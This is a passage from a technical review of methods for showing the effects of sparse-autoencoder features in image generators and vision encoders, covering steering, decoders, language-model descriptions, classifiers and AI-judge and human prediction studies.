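at the selected positions. The vector û_k is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and R(t) is the typical length of the model's activation vectors at denoising step t. If this length is 200 at one step and 400 at another, ρ = 0.15 means additions of 30 and 60. This keeps the push in proportion to the activations, which Daujotas's constant C does not attempt.

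Applying a feature more strongly doesn't always make its effect clearer. In one example, a feature turned a dress red. Raising the strength ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not bring the dress closer to the description, but it nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture. Someone making an icon could easily miss this side effect, because an icon has no surrounding scene to preserve.

### Multi-step generation

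With a one-step generator, the researcher also doesn't have to choose when to steer. Most generators build an image over many denoising steps, and a feature can have different effects at different steps. A separate question is whether it makes sense to steer multi-step generators with features learned from a single step.

Surkov and colleagues trained all their SDXL Turbo autoencoders on one-step generation, then tested them on four-step generation and on SDXL, the multi-step model on which SDXL Turbo is based. The autoencoders still explained much of the variance throughout, and after the first steps largely the same features remained active. Steering also worked in SDXL, provided the researchers accounted for classifier-free guidance. Adding a tiger-texture feature equally to the runs with and without text produced no visible tiger texture, even at twice the usual strength.

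*D-Scope* reports a similar transfer from SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, to its multi-step teacher, SANA. With the better of two ways to select features, steering moved the target area towards the requested description almost as far in SANA (an average gain of 0.028) as in SANA-Sprint (0.031). These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the best steering strength for each case. The rest of the picture changed about 50% more in SANA. The borrowed dictionary does not seem to be the cause, because a comparison method that uses no dictionary showed the same increase.

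Surkov and colleagues steered SDXL during different parts of its 25-step process to find out when a feature has its effect. Steering from start to finish changed the picture heavily, while starting later preserved more of the original. They used the same feature in each time window, which separates the effect of timing from the choice of feature. Features from up.0.1 began to work later than features from down.2.1.

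Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied timing in more detail in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the generation process. They used the features active at the first step to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the finished image. They scored the predictions as the area shared by the predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area the two covered. The score was already about 0.26 at the first step, when the model's visible output gave no hint of the scene, and had nearly stopped rising by the middle of the process.

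Their steering results fit this pattern. By strengthening features for a bee, a book or a dog during the first 40% of the process, they could place the object in a chosen quarter of the image. Steering features they had selected for their style changed mainly lines and edges in this early stage. In the middle of the process, steering other style features added a cartoon look or a sandy texture without changing the layout. These comparisons are weaker evidence about timing than the moving windows of Surkov and colleagues, because the early and middle features came from different dictionaries and so may differ in meaning as well as in timing.

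SDXL Turbo seems to follow the same sequence within a single step, setting composition in down.2.1 and then colour and texture in up.0.1. A one-step icon can therefore show either kind of feature, but only if its maker selects the right block.

If each denoising step has its own dictionary, a feature has no single decoder vector that a researcher could use to steer every step. The researcher must first match features between dictionaries, and the matches may be wrong. Later work therefore tries to cover all the steps with one dictionary. *TIDE* (2025) scales and shifts the activation vectors according to the denoising step, because their distribution changes considerably over time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on complete sequences of steps, so each feature has its own course over time. Showing the effect of such a feature would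 require a series of pictures, or at least a note of the steps at which it was steered.

*DifFRACT* (2026) studies FLUX Schnell with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. The results support using information about the denoising step. Without it, the transcoders for the text side of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

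*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary across the blocks of a U-Net and the denoising steps, so researchers can compare features between blocks without matching separate dictionaries. The paper reports that different features represent the same concept in successive blocks, and that styles have distributed representations. An icon of one feature in one block may therefore show only part of how the model produces a style.

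## Showing a feature's effect in a model that does not generate images

An encoder such as DINOv3 turns an image into vectors but cannot turn vectors into an image. Strengthening one of its features changes the vectors, but nobody can see what has changed by reading a thousand numbers. Researchers therefore attach another component to the encoder, such as a decoder that generates an image, a language model that writes a description, or a classifier that assigns labels. What a person learns about the feature then depends partly on what that component can output.

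### Decoding the steered patches

Gu and colleagues draw images from the features of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, an encoder that learned from images together with text. Both encoders divide an image into 256 patches and represent each patch with 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder has 16,384 features and works on the second-to-last layer. To show one feature, the researchers:

1. run the encoder on a photograph and compute the feature's activation in every patch;
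2. rank the patches by activation and keep the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the total, with a minimum of four patches;
3. scale the feature in those patches and leave the others alone;
4. run the encoder's last layer;
5. pass the resulting patch vectors to a decoder, which draws an image;
6. compare this image with the one the decoder draws from the unedited vectors.

Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1 in five patches and zero elsewhere. The two strongest patches account for 80% of the total of 20, but the minimum of four patches adds two more. This rule keeps the edit away from parts of the image where the feature is barely present. Comparing two decoded images, rather than a decoded image and the photograph, excludes most of the decoder's ordinary errors.

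The decoder comes from work on generating images. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) showed that a fairly small decoder can rebuild images from the vectors of an encoder whose own weights stay fixed. *RAE-AR* (2026) gives the usual training objective for a rebuilt image x̂ and an original x:

L = L1(x̂, x) + ω_L LPIPS(x̂, x) + ω_G λ GAN(x̂, x)

The L1 term penalises differences between pixels. LPIPS compares the two images using the internal features of another network, so it penalises differences that people tend to notice. The GAN term penalises images that a further network can distinguish from real ones. The weights ω_L, ω_G and λ balance the terms.

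Under this objective, the decoder fills in any detail that the patch vector doesn't determine, such as the exact texture of a feather, and the GAN term rewards a realistic texture over a blur. A steered vector can therefore produce a convincing detail that the feature did not specify. The decoder acts much like a learned prior in activation maximisation, but it generates the image directly instead of searching for one. Gu and colleagues chose this decoder over a diffusion generator partly because repeated denoising makes it less certain that a detail comes from the feature.

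How much detail the decoder has to fill in depends on the vectors it receives. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), the source of the decoders that Gu and colleagues use, reports that combining several of an encoder's last layers improves reconstruction. Gu and colleagues use only the last layer, so the decoder has to fill in more detail. But using earlier layers as well would give the decoder conflicting information, because those layers would still contain the unedited version of the feature.

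### Reaching the summary vector through the patches

The decoder accepts only patch vectors, so editing the encoder's summary vector (the CLS token) would not change the picture. Gu and colleagues instead train a second autoencoder, with 4,096 features, on DINOv3's final summary vector and look for changes to the patches that would raise one of these features.

Let y be the activation of the chosen summary feature. For each patch p, the gradient g_p is the direction in which a small change to the patch vector raises y fastest. The researchers keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length. They then calculate how much y would respond to each patch feature k:

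q_pk = g_p · w_k

A large q_pk means that strengthening feature k in patch p would raise y. But the feature may not be present in the photograph at all, so the ranking also takes its activation z_pk into account:

σ_k = Σ_p |z_pk q_pk|

For example, a single patch might have three features. Feature A has an activation of 10 and a sensitivity q of 0.4, so its score is 4. Feature B has a sensitivity of 0.9 but is inactive, so its score is 0. Feature C has an activation of 30 and a sensitivity of 0.01, so its score is 0.3. Feature A ranks first, although y is more sensitive to B.

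The researchers keep the K features with the highest scores and add up their decoder vectors, weighted by sensitivity:

v_p = Σ_k q_pk w_k

They rescale the result so that the whole edit has a fixed length, a fraction s of the combined length of all the patch vectors. Since q_pk is the product of the gradient and w_k, this sum is a filtered gradient that keeps only the parts of g_p that lie along features the photograph contains.

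Gu and colleagues ranked features by sensitivity alone, without the activation term. Of the 128 features they kept, 96% were inactive in the selected patches. The resulting edits worked slightly better with only a few features at low strength, but became unstable as the strength increased.

The calculation does not use the summary feature's decoder vector. It builds the edit from whatever raises the feature's activation, so the picture shows what the feature responds to rather than how it affects later computations. In this respect the method is closer to activation maximisation than to steering. It starts from a photograph and uses the patch features to restrict which changes are allowed.

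The picture also shows the combined effect of many patch features. In the examples, the result kept changing noticeably until K reached about 128. The highest-scoring patch feature was often strongest in the background, which Gu and colleagues connect with earlier work on features that mark an object's presence by being active elsewhere in the image. Changing this feature alone altered almost the entire image. Adding more patch features produced more specific edits, such as turning a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

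### Why the raw gradient works less well

A simpler method would move the patches along g_p itself, which by definition raises y fastest for a very small step. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods on 128 summary features, with five bird photographs for each, using the same patches and edit length for both. After drawing each edited image, they ran the encoder on it and measured the summary feature again.

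| Edit | Strength s | Change in patch vectors after the last layer | Change in the feature before drawing | Change in the feature after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.01 | 4,164 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 256 patch features | 0.01 | 442 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Raw gradient | 0.03 | 16,025 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 patch features | 0.03 | 1,576 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

At s = 0.01, both edits have an initial length of about 141, but the encoder's last layer enlarges the raw-gradient edit about thirty times and the other edit only about three times. At this strength, the raw gradient still produces the larger response after re-encoding, but it changes the image more than a hundred times as much in squared error. At s = 0.03, the image loses coherence and the feature ends up weaker than before the edit, even though its activation inside the encoder had risen sharply.

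This is probably because the raw gradient includes directions in which the vectors of real images hardly vary. Moving along them raises the activation, but the decoder cannot turn the result into an image with the corresponding property. Olah and colleagues had a similar problem when they optimised pixels without any rule about what images look like and got meaningless patterns. Decoder vectors learned from real images provide such a rule.

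The filtered edit is also more selective than the raw gradient. Gu and colleagues divided the change in the chosen feature by the average change in all other summary features. With more than 32 patch features, the filtered edit had the higher ratio, even when they adjusted the strengths so that both edits changed the chosen feature by about the same amount. Very strong positive edits reduced this advantage because they affected more of the other features.

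### Checking the picture by re-encoding it

The same round trip can test pictures of patch features. If a picture is supposed to show more of a feature, running the encoder on it should give the feature a higher activation. Gu and colleagues compare this activation with the one they get from an unedited decoded image, and report three measures:

| Measure | Patch features | Summary features |
|---|---|---|
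| Edits that changed the feature in the intended direction | 64.4% | 87.0% |
| Series of edits in which a higher strength always gave a higher activation | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| Average rank correlation between strength and response | 0.71 | 0.93 |

For patch features, a series uses γ values of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the activation changes by −3, −1, 0, 2 and 1. Every edit moves the activation in the intended direction, but the series fails the second measure because the last response is lower than the one before it. The third measure, rank correlation, is still 0.9, so the second is much stricter.

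A result of 64.4% is not very reassuring for a method that presents its pictures as direct evidence of a feature's meaning, since random responses would go the right way half the time if none were exactly zero. However, the measure also counts a response of zero as a failure, and a sparse feature can easily be inactive in a redrawn image. The remaining 35.6% of pictures may therefore not all show the opposite of what the researcher intended, because in some the change may have been too small to remain after decoding.

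The figure is higher for summary features partly because of how the edits are made. Edits to summary features follow a gradient chosen to raise the same activation that the check measures, whereas a patch edit follows the feature's decoder vector, which was not chosen for that purpose. Gu and colleagues instead credit the combination of many complementary patch features, and both explanations could be right. They also attribute the failures to imperfections in the autoencoder and the decoder, but the check can't separate the two because the change passes through both.

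### Asking a language model what it sees

A language model can replace the decoder if it has already learned to work with the encoder's vectors. Ferrando and colleagues used two models that handle images and text, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Gemma 3's image encoder stayed fixed while its language model learned to use it, whereas InternVL3's encoder continued to train along with its language model. The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder and on a later layer of Gemma 3's.

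Their procedure starts with a white image, though black or noise images work about as well. The encoder processes the image up to the chosen layer, where the researchers add αw_k to the vector at every position (4,096 positions for Gemma 3 and 256 for InternVL3). The remaining layers run as usual, and the language model receives the result with a request to describe the highlighted element.

Each description takes a single run of the model. The method also works on features that would be hard to recognise in an isolated picture. One description was "Long, receding perspective created by converging lines, evoking a sense of depth and distance". A decoder would have to draw a particular road or corridor to show perspective, and the viewer would have to work out that the choice of scene was incidental.

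The replacement test described earlier is evidence that the language model's description depends on the direction of the large vector added to the blank image, and that the model doesn't just produce some plausible description whatever the direction. The test used random vectors to check whether any vector of that size would have the same effect, and other features' directions to check whether any meaningful direction would. In both cases, images generated from the resulting descriptions barely activated the original feature.

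A second test gave a smaller difference. The researchers had a segmentation model mark the areas of real images that matched each description, then measured the overlap with the areas where the feature was active. The average overlap was 0.204 with the correct direction, 0.149 with a random vector and 0.138 with another feature's direction. In a third test, which used CLIP to compare descriptions with images, the correct direction scored only slightly higher (0.186) than a random vector (0.179). The direction made a difference in all three tests, but the size of that difference varied greatly.

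These controls show that the descriptions depend on the feature, but not that every word does. A description of thin branches with dark berries could score well because of the branches even if the language model added the berries. The prompt makes such additions more likely by requiring an answer that begins with "The highlighted element in the image is a". The language model therefore has to name a thing even when the feature represents brightness or position.

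A feature's description also depends partly on the language model that writes it. Ferrando and colleagues described Gemma's features using the largest version of Gemma 3, the same version that described a bird in an unsteered white image. When they replaced it with smaller versions but kept the encoder and features the same, the descriptions scored lower. Larger models may express the same information more accurately, but a higher average score doesn't rule out invented details in individual descriptions.

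The method also needs a language model that can interpret the encoder's vectors. DINOv3 was trained without text and does not come with one, so a researcher would have to train a connection between DINOv3 and a language model, which would be another source of error.

### Reading the change in a prediction

A classifier shows less of a feature's effect, but what it shows is easier to check. Stevens and colleagues trained a linear layer to identify 200 bird species from CLIP's summary vector, with 79.9% accuracy. In their interface, a user selects part of a photograph, such as a blue jay's wing, and sees the features that are strongest there, with example images for each. The examples for one feature suggested blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

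Similarly, suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the model's output from a tropical kingbird to a gray kingbird, which has a grey chest. Suppressing one for dark markings changed it from a Canada warbler to a Wilson's warbler, which lacks the black necklace. In each case, the user forms a hypothesis about the feature from the example images and then tests it. The result supports the hypothesis because the new species lacks the trait the feature was thought to represent.

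For segmentation, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear layer on DINOv2's patch vectors to give each patch one of 151 labels. When they suppressed a sand feature across the whole image, the labels on the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water". Most other patches kept their labels, although they were edited too. Suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van from the segmentation, which suggests that the feature is broader than the name they gave it. The evidence is a set of chosen examples, with no figure for how often such edits work.

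The new label needs careful interpretation. A linear layer gives each label j a score a_j · h + b_j. If it read the steered vector directly, scaling feature k would change that score by

(γ − 1) z_k (a_j · w_k)

The feature's effect on a label would then depend only on how well w_k lines up with a_j. This is an approximation because there is one more encoder layer between the edit and the labels.

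Suppose a patch has scores of 5 for sand, 4 for earth, 3.5 for water and 0 for tree. Converting them to probabilities gives 63% for sand and 23% for earth. If suppressing the feature lowers the sand score to 2 and leaves the others unchanged, earth rises to 57% and becomes the prediction, although its score is still 4. Earth replaces sand because it had the second-highest score, so the new prediction does not show what the feature means, or that the sand feature had been inhibiting a representation of earth.

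The labels also limit which of a feature's effects are visible. A bird species classifier has no label for a brighter background, and a change in plumage doesn't show if it is too small to alter the predicted species. Looking at all the scores instead of only the winning label can reveal smaller changes in plumage, but it still can't show that the background became brighter.

### Replacing trained labels with a word list

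*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* shows a feature's effect without training a classifier. Because CLIP can compare an image with any text, the paper measures how the feature changes the probability of each word in a list of 5,000. It sets the feature to the same high activation in every patch and averages the changes over many images.

The researchers measured how concentrated a feature's effect is by squaring the changes in probability and adding them up. If a feature moves nearly all the probability to one word that had almost none before, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, each word contributes 1/n², and the total is 1/n. They called a feature steerable if its score was above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally favoured words.

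Of 12,000 features from one of CLIP's last layers, 1,322 passed this threshold. About 100, including a feature for dragons, moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A feature labelled "apache" had a more diffuse effect, spread over words related to helicopters. The score measures only how concentrated the effect is, so a feature that favoured two unrelated words would score as high as one that favoured two synonyms.

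About nine in ten features did not meet the threshold. Some may have little effect on CLIP's output, and others may work only in combination with other features. The word list can also be the cause. For one feature, the probability was spread over "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground", "rings" and other words, with none clearly ahead. The researchers think the word for the feature's concept was missing from the list. Because this method can only distribute probability among the listed words, it could not combine several of them into a description, as a language model could have done.

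Accuracy is an even narrower way to read an effect. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, strengthened all the active features in CLIP's summary vector at once and measured whether the model classified images better. If x is the summary vector, b the autoencoder's constant offset and ε the error in its reconstruction, the edited vector is, before rescaling,

x + α(x − b) + αε

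Since b is close to the average vector, the edit exaggerates whatever makes an image unusual. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the edit raised the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 64.0% to 68.1%. This shows that the features carry information useful for classification, but it doesn't show what any single feature means.

Their results also show how much keeping the residual can matter. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in many categories, classifying from the autoencoder's reconstructions alone reduced accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points with the weaker version of CLIP. Adding only the difference to the original vector raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

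### Which methods need a real image

| Added component | Starting image in these studies | What the component contributes | What it has difficulty expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | A photograph that contains the feature | Realistic detail learned from real images | Changes that don't survive in the patch vectors |
| Language model | A blank image | Words, and whatever it tends to describe by default | Exact positions, and properties without a short name |
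| Trained classifier or segmentation layer | A photograph | A fixed set of labels | Changes that leave the labels the same |
| CLIP with a word list | Many photographs | The words on the list | Concepts that need a phrase or a missing word |

Two of these methods make no assumptions about which inputs activate the feature. Ferrando and colleagues use no photographs. The word-list method uses photographs, but the feature doesn't have to be active in them because the researchers set its activation directly. Gu and colleagues scale the feature's activation, so they need a photograph in which it is already active. Their pictures therefore combine input-centric evidence, used to choose the photograph and the patches, with output-centric evidence from the edit.

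The methods that use photographs could start from a blank image instead, but the results would be harder to interpret. A decoder would receive vectors unlike those of any photograph. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* describes adding noise to the decoder's training inputs so that it can handle imperfect vectors, but a white image with one feature raised everywhere probably departs much further from what the decoder was trained on. A classifier of bird species would have to assign a species to the white image even before any steering. The word-list method would be the easiest to adapt.

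A photograph can also supply the object that a feature changes. Gu and colleagues show a summary feature that makes car headlights taller and brighter, and a white image has no headlights to change. They applied the edit to three cars and saw the same change in each, so the effect is less likely to depend on one photograph. But all three photographs contain cars, so they don't show what the feature would do in images without them.

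## Whether seeing effects makes features easier to understand

Showing a feature's effects might make the feature easier to reason about in three ways. It might separate properties that usually appear together in images. It might make features easier to compare, because their effects can be shown against a shared baseline. And it might help people predict the feature's behaviour better than seeing only the images that activate it. Researchers have measured prediction most carefully, though mostly with AI models as judges and with activation as the behaviour to predict.

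### Separating a feature from its usual surroundings

Ferrando and colleagues compared two descriptions of each feature, one based on a steered white image and the other on the five images that activated the feature most. They scored each description by how well the image areas matching its words overlapped with the areas where the feature was active, then picked the 300 features with the largest difference in score. For many of these, the description from steering accurately identified a background, while the top examples led the language model to describe an animal in front of it.

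To count such cases, the researchers had Gemma 3 sort the descriptions into backgrounds, animals and everything else. They then counted the features described as backgrounds under steering but as animals under another method. One of the other methods combined steering with top examples by steering the encoder while it processed them.

| How the top examples marked the feature | Gemma 3, examples only | Gemma 3, combination | InternVL3, examples only | InternVL3, combination |
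|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the active areas | 125 | 116 | 125 | 117 |
| Inactive areas hidden | 23 | 12 | 19 | 13 |

The paper reports the 125 cases for Gemma 3 as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, as it correctly reports for InternVL3. Since 47.7% would be 143 cases, either the count or the percentage for Gemma 3 is wrong.

Neither figure shows how common the bias is, because the researchers selected these features for disagreement. The 300 features are about 4% of the 7,690 live features in Gemma's middle-layer dictionary. If no other feature had the problem, the 125 cases would be 1.6% of the dictionary. The true share could be higher, since descriptions can be wrong without differing so much in score.

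Steering has a count of zero by definition, because the count includes only features that steering described as backgrounds, not animals. A fairer comparison would include the opposite error, where the top examples correctly suggest a background and steering suggests an animal. Such errors are possible, since the largest version of Gemma 3 described a bird when shown the white image without any steering.

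Hiding the parts of each photograph where the feature is inactive is simpler than steering and also removes most of the bias towards animals in descriptions of background features. It reduced the count for Gemma 3 from 125 to 23. A heatmap leaves the whole animal visible, and the language model apparently describes it despite the highlighting. Hiding the inactive parts had mixed effects on Gemma's descriptions in general. They matched the active areas and the photographs slightly better than descriptions made with heatmaps, but images generated from them activated the features less.

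Steering can also fail to show a property that other evidence makes clear. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, a 2026 paper on features in diffusion models, discusses a feature for diagonal composition. An image optimised for this feature shows clear slanting strokes, but the steered images have no consistent diagonals and look like whatever the model generates without a prompt. The paper found steering uninformative for the features it studied, and notes that steering shows a feature's downstream effects instead of what activates it. Effects can separate two properties only if at least one of them visibly changes the output from the chosen baseline.

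### Comparing features from a shared baseline

Daujotas made his icons from a standard template so that people could compare features quickly. He reports that a human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen icons clearly displayed the intervention. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 4.5 percentage points either way, but relying on one person's judgement of what counts as clear adds more uncertainty than that.

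The reviewer also judged each icon by itself. A clear icon of a robin may not help anyone distinguish the feature from a similar one for thrushes, and it may give the wrong idea of when the feature is active. The labels, which Gemini wrote from each feature's icon and top examples, did less well than the icons. The reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great. Daujotas found that the icons helped with otherwise ambiguous features, but he gives no score for labels written without them.

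A direct test of comparability would show people two features at a time and ask how they differ, with some participants seeing icons made from the same template and others seeing top examples. None of the studies here did this. Gu and colleagues show each feature's effects on that feature's own top-activating photographs, so the photograph changes along with the feature. Ferrando and colleagues use the same white image for every feature but score each description separately.

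Ferrando and colleagues give one example of how comparable descriptions might help. Earlier researchers had reported features for depth and perspective that seemed unique to DINOv2. When Ferrando and colleagues searched their own descriptions by meaning, they found apparent counterparts in Gemma's encoder, with steering descriptions that mentioned blurred backgrounds and converging lines. They call this evidence anecdotal. The example also doesn't isolate the benefit of a shared baseline, because descriptions of top examples can be searched in the same way.

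### Predicting which image activates a feature more

Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether effects add information. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra some evidence about a feature, then showed it two new images and asked which one activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time.

The test used four image collections: NABirds and CUB (birds), Cars (car models), and ImageNet. For each collection and each of two encoders, there were 5,000 questions, made from 1,000 features with five pairs of images each. The two images in a pair had to be more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation in one had to be less than 15% of its activation in the other. A judge therefore couldn't usually succeed by noticing that one image showed a bird and the other a truck.

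Every condition included top examples as evidence, except one that gave only a text description. Some conditions added effects, which were the top examples decoded with the feature weakened and strengthened. Others added low-activating examples, which are images where the feature is weakest. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Images and encoder | Top examples | Top examples and effects | Top and low-activating examples | All three |
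|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

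On birds and cars, adding effects raised the score by an average of 1.5 points when the judge had only top examples, and by 1.4 points when it also had low-activating examples. This supports the researchers' view that effects provide information the other images don't. If low-activating examples had supplied the same information, the gain should have shrunk more.

The gains are small compared with the noise in any one row. With 5,000 independent questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and the true error is probably larger because the five questions about each feature are probably not independent. However, the judge answered the same questions in each condition, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the separate scores. Scores also rose in all six rows for birds and cars, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

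A simple model gives a sense of the size of these gains. Suppose the judge either understands a feature and always answers correctly, or doesn't understand it and guesses. If it understands a share u of the features, its accuracy is

a = u + (1 − u)/2, so u = 2a − 1

For NABirds with DINOv3, the judge behaves as though it understood 33% of the features with top examples, 36% with effects added, 46% with low-activating examples added instead, and 50% with all three. These figures are only a rough guide because understanding comes in degrees.

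### Why low-activating examples help more

Low-activating examples raised the score by an average of 6.0 points on birds and cars, about four times as much as effects did. They also need no steering or image decoder.

Low-activating examples help partly because they show what a feature does not represent. Suppose all the top examples show perched birds with white tails. If the low-activating examples also include perched birds, but with dark tails, the judge can rule out perching. Gu and colleagues therefore describe such examples as a kind of indirect intervention. The judge still can't use them to separate properties that always appear together, so steering should have an advantage in those cases.

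The test may also favour low-activating examples. In each question, the judge has to tell an image with high activation from one with low activation, and these examples show that difference directly. Effects show what happens when the feature changes, so the judge has to work out what that implies about a new photograph.

The instructions make the gain from effects slightly less certain. Most of them mention a coloured overlay that shows where the feature is active in each top example. The instructions for all three kinds of evidence mention it, but those for only top and low-activating examples don't. If the overlay was missing when only those examples were shown, its absence could account for some of the apparent gain from effects.

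In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, marking a feature's location better on ordinary photographs helped more than adding effects. Replacing outlines around the active patches with an overlay raised the score for top examples from 67.0% to 70.6%, and adding effects to the overlay then raised it to 72.1%.

### Where effects did not help

With DINOv3 on ImageNet, showing effects lowered the score from 74.7% to 71.4%, and from 76.9% to 76.2% when the judge also had low-activating examples. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the more active image easier to identify. This can explain why effects help less on ImageNet, but it doesn't explain why they lowered the score.

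The harm may come from decoded pictures that show the wrong change. The judge is instructed to look for a consistent change between the weakened and strengthened versions, so a misleading change could override a correct impression from the photographs. In the re-encoding check, many patch edits didn't change the feature as intended. Gu and colleagues don't test whether these failures caused the drop on ImageNet, and the same method produced small gains on ImageNet with SigLIP 2.

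The choice of features may have made effects look less useful than they are. Gu and colleagues' benchmark left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. Ferrando and colleagues found the clearest advantage for steering among background features, so the benchmark largely excludes the cases where effects might help most.

It also has no condition in which the judge saw effects without top examples, and the effects started from those same photographs. The scores therefore don't show how much a person or model could learn from an icon made from a blank image or a template.

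### What a written description loses

Many tools reduce the evidence about a feature to a short label. Gu and colleagues tested how this changes the benefit of seeing a feature's effects, using 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3. In one condition, the judge saw the images directly. In the other, the same model first wrote one sentence about the feature, and the judge saw only that sentence.

| Evidence | Judge sees a sentence | Judge sees the images |
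|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top examples and effects | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top and low-activating examples | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Adding effects to the top and low-activating examples raised the judge's score by 3.5 points when it saw all the images, but gave no improvement when it saw only a sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that one sentence can't hold all the information, which is plausible for a feature that involves a particular colour in a particular place.

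Alternatively, the judge may be comparing images without forming a clear idea of the feature. A strengthened picture may simply look more like the test image with the higher activation. The sentence condition removes this shortcut, so it tests more strictly whether seeing effects leads to a better explanation. In that condition, effects helped only when low-activating examples were absent.

Results from 200 features also vary. Top examples with DINOv3 on NABirds scored 63.4% in this test but 70.6% in the comparison of overlays and outlines, so a difference of one or two points in either test means little.

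### Descriptions from effects alone

Ferrando and colleagues did test effects without any examples. They compared descriptions based on the steered white image alone, on top examples alone, and on their combination of the two. They used the same measures as in their replacement test, which include overlap, CLIP score and two scores for images generated from a description. The first, ranking, is how often the generated images activate the feature more than a random test image does. The second is the feature's average activation on the generated images.

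The table gives the results for Gemma's encoder, with heatmaps on the top examples.

| Layer and evidence | Overlap | Ranking | Activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, steering only | 0.211 | 67.5% | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Middle, top examples | 0.198 | 79.1% | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Middle, combination | 0.203 | 83.8% | 0.505 | 0.189 |
| Later, steering only | 0.204 | 77.3% | 1.473 | 0.182 |
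| Later, top examples | 0.186 | 85.7% | 1.609 | 0.187 |
| Later, combination | 0.183 | 90.8% | 2.156 | 0.186 |

Steering alone does worse than top examples on every measure except overlap. Combining the two clearly does best on ranking and activation. Ferrando and colleagues say the combination gives the best explanations across all measures, but in the later layer it has the lowest overlap of the three methods and a CLIP score slightly below that of top examples.

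The differences in overlap and CLIP score may not mean much. Gu and colleagues calculated similar scores for their written descriptions of bird features and found almost no difference between kinds of evidence. The CLIP scores ranged from 0.202 to 0.204, although the same kinds of evidence differed by several points in the prediction test. They conclude that these scores don't capture fine distinctions such as the markings on a bird. ImageNet features are often broader, so the scores may work better there, but ranking and activation are more convincing evidence for the combination.

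The success of the combination also doesn't show that people would benefit equally from seeing effects next to examples. Ferrando and colleagues add the feature's direction to every patch while the encoder processes the photographs, rather than giving the language model a separate picture of the effect. This makes the feature more prominent in what the language model receives. It may help by directing the language model to the right property, without showing it what the feature does later in the network.

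Steering works well for some features, which average scores don't show. When Ferrando and colleagues used their measures to choose the best of the three descriptions for each feature, the combined description was best most often, but steering alone was best about as often as top examples alone. Steering also produced descriptions of simpler properties, such as textures and patterns.

Descriptions from top examples scored better when they were close in meaning to the steering description of the same feature, except on CLIP score for Gemma. A researcher with thousands of labels could therefore use steering to find the ones that need checking, even if the steering descriptions are not good enough to use as labels.

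### What people learn from pictures of features

How well a model does as a judge is only indirect evidence about people. The best human studies are older and concern activation maximisation, which produces pictures that show what activates a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants pictures for a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions) of Inception v1. The participants then chose which of two photographs activated the channel strongly.

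Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with natural photographs that strongly activated the channel. They were also more confident with the photographs, and on average 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than other participants. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

The test may have given photographs an advantage, since participants made predictions about other photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a model behaves on natural images. Their experiment involved only 10 people, but a second one with 23 gave the same overall result.

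That second experiment also varied how many pictures participants saw. With one strongly activating image, they answered correctly about 73% of the time for photographs and 64% for optimised images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% and 72%. Both the larger number of images and the weakly activating ones tended to help, and three participants said the weakly activating images had mattered to their decisions. This fits the large gain from low-activating examples in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, which used an AI judge, and suggests that such examples help people too.

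Largely the same group then tested more directly whether optimised images reveal what causes a unit to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should expect covering the eyes to reduce its activation more than covering the tail.

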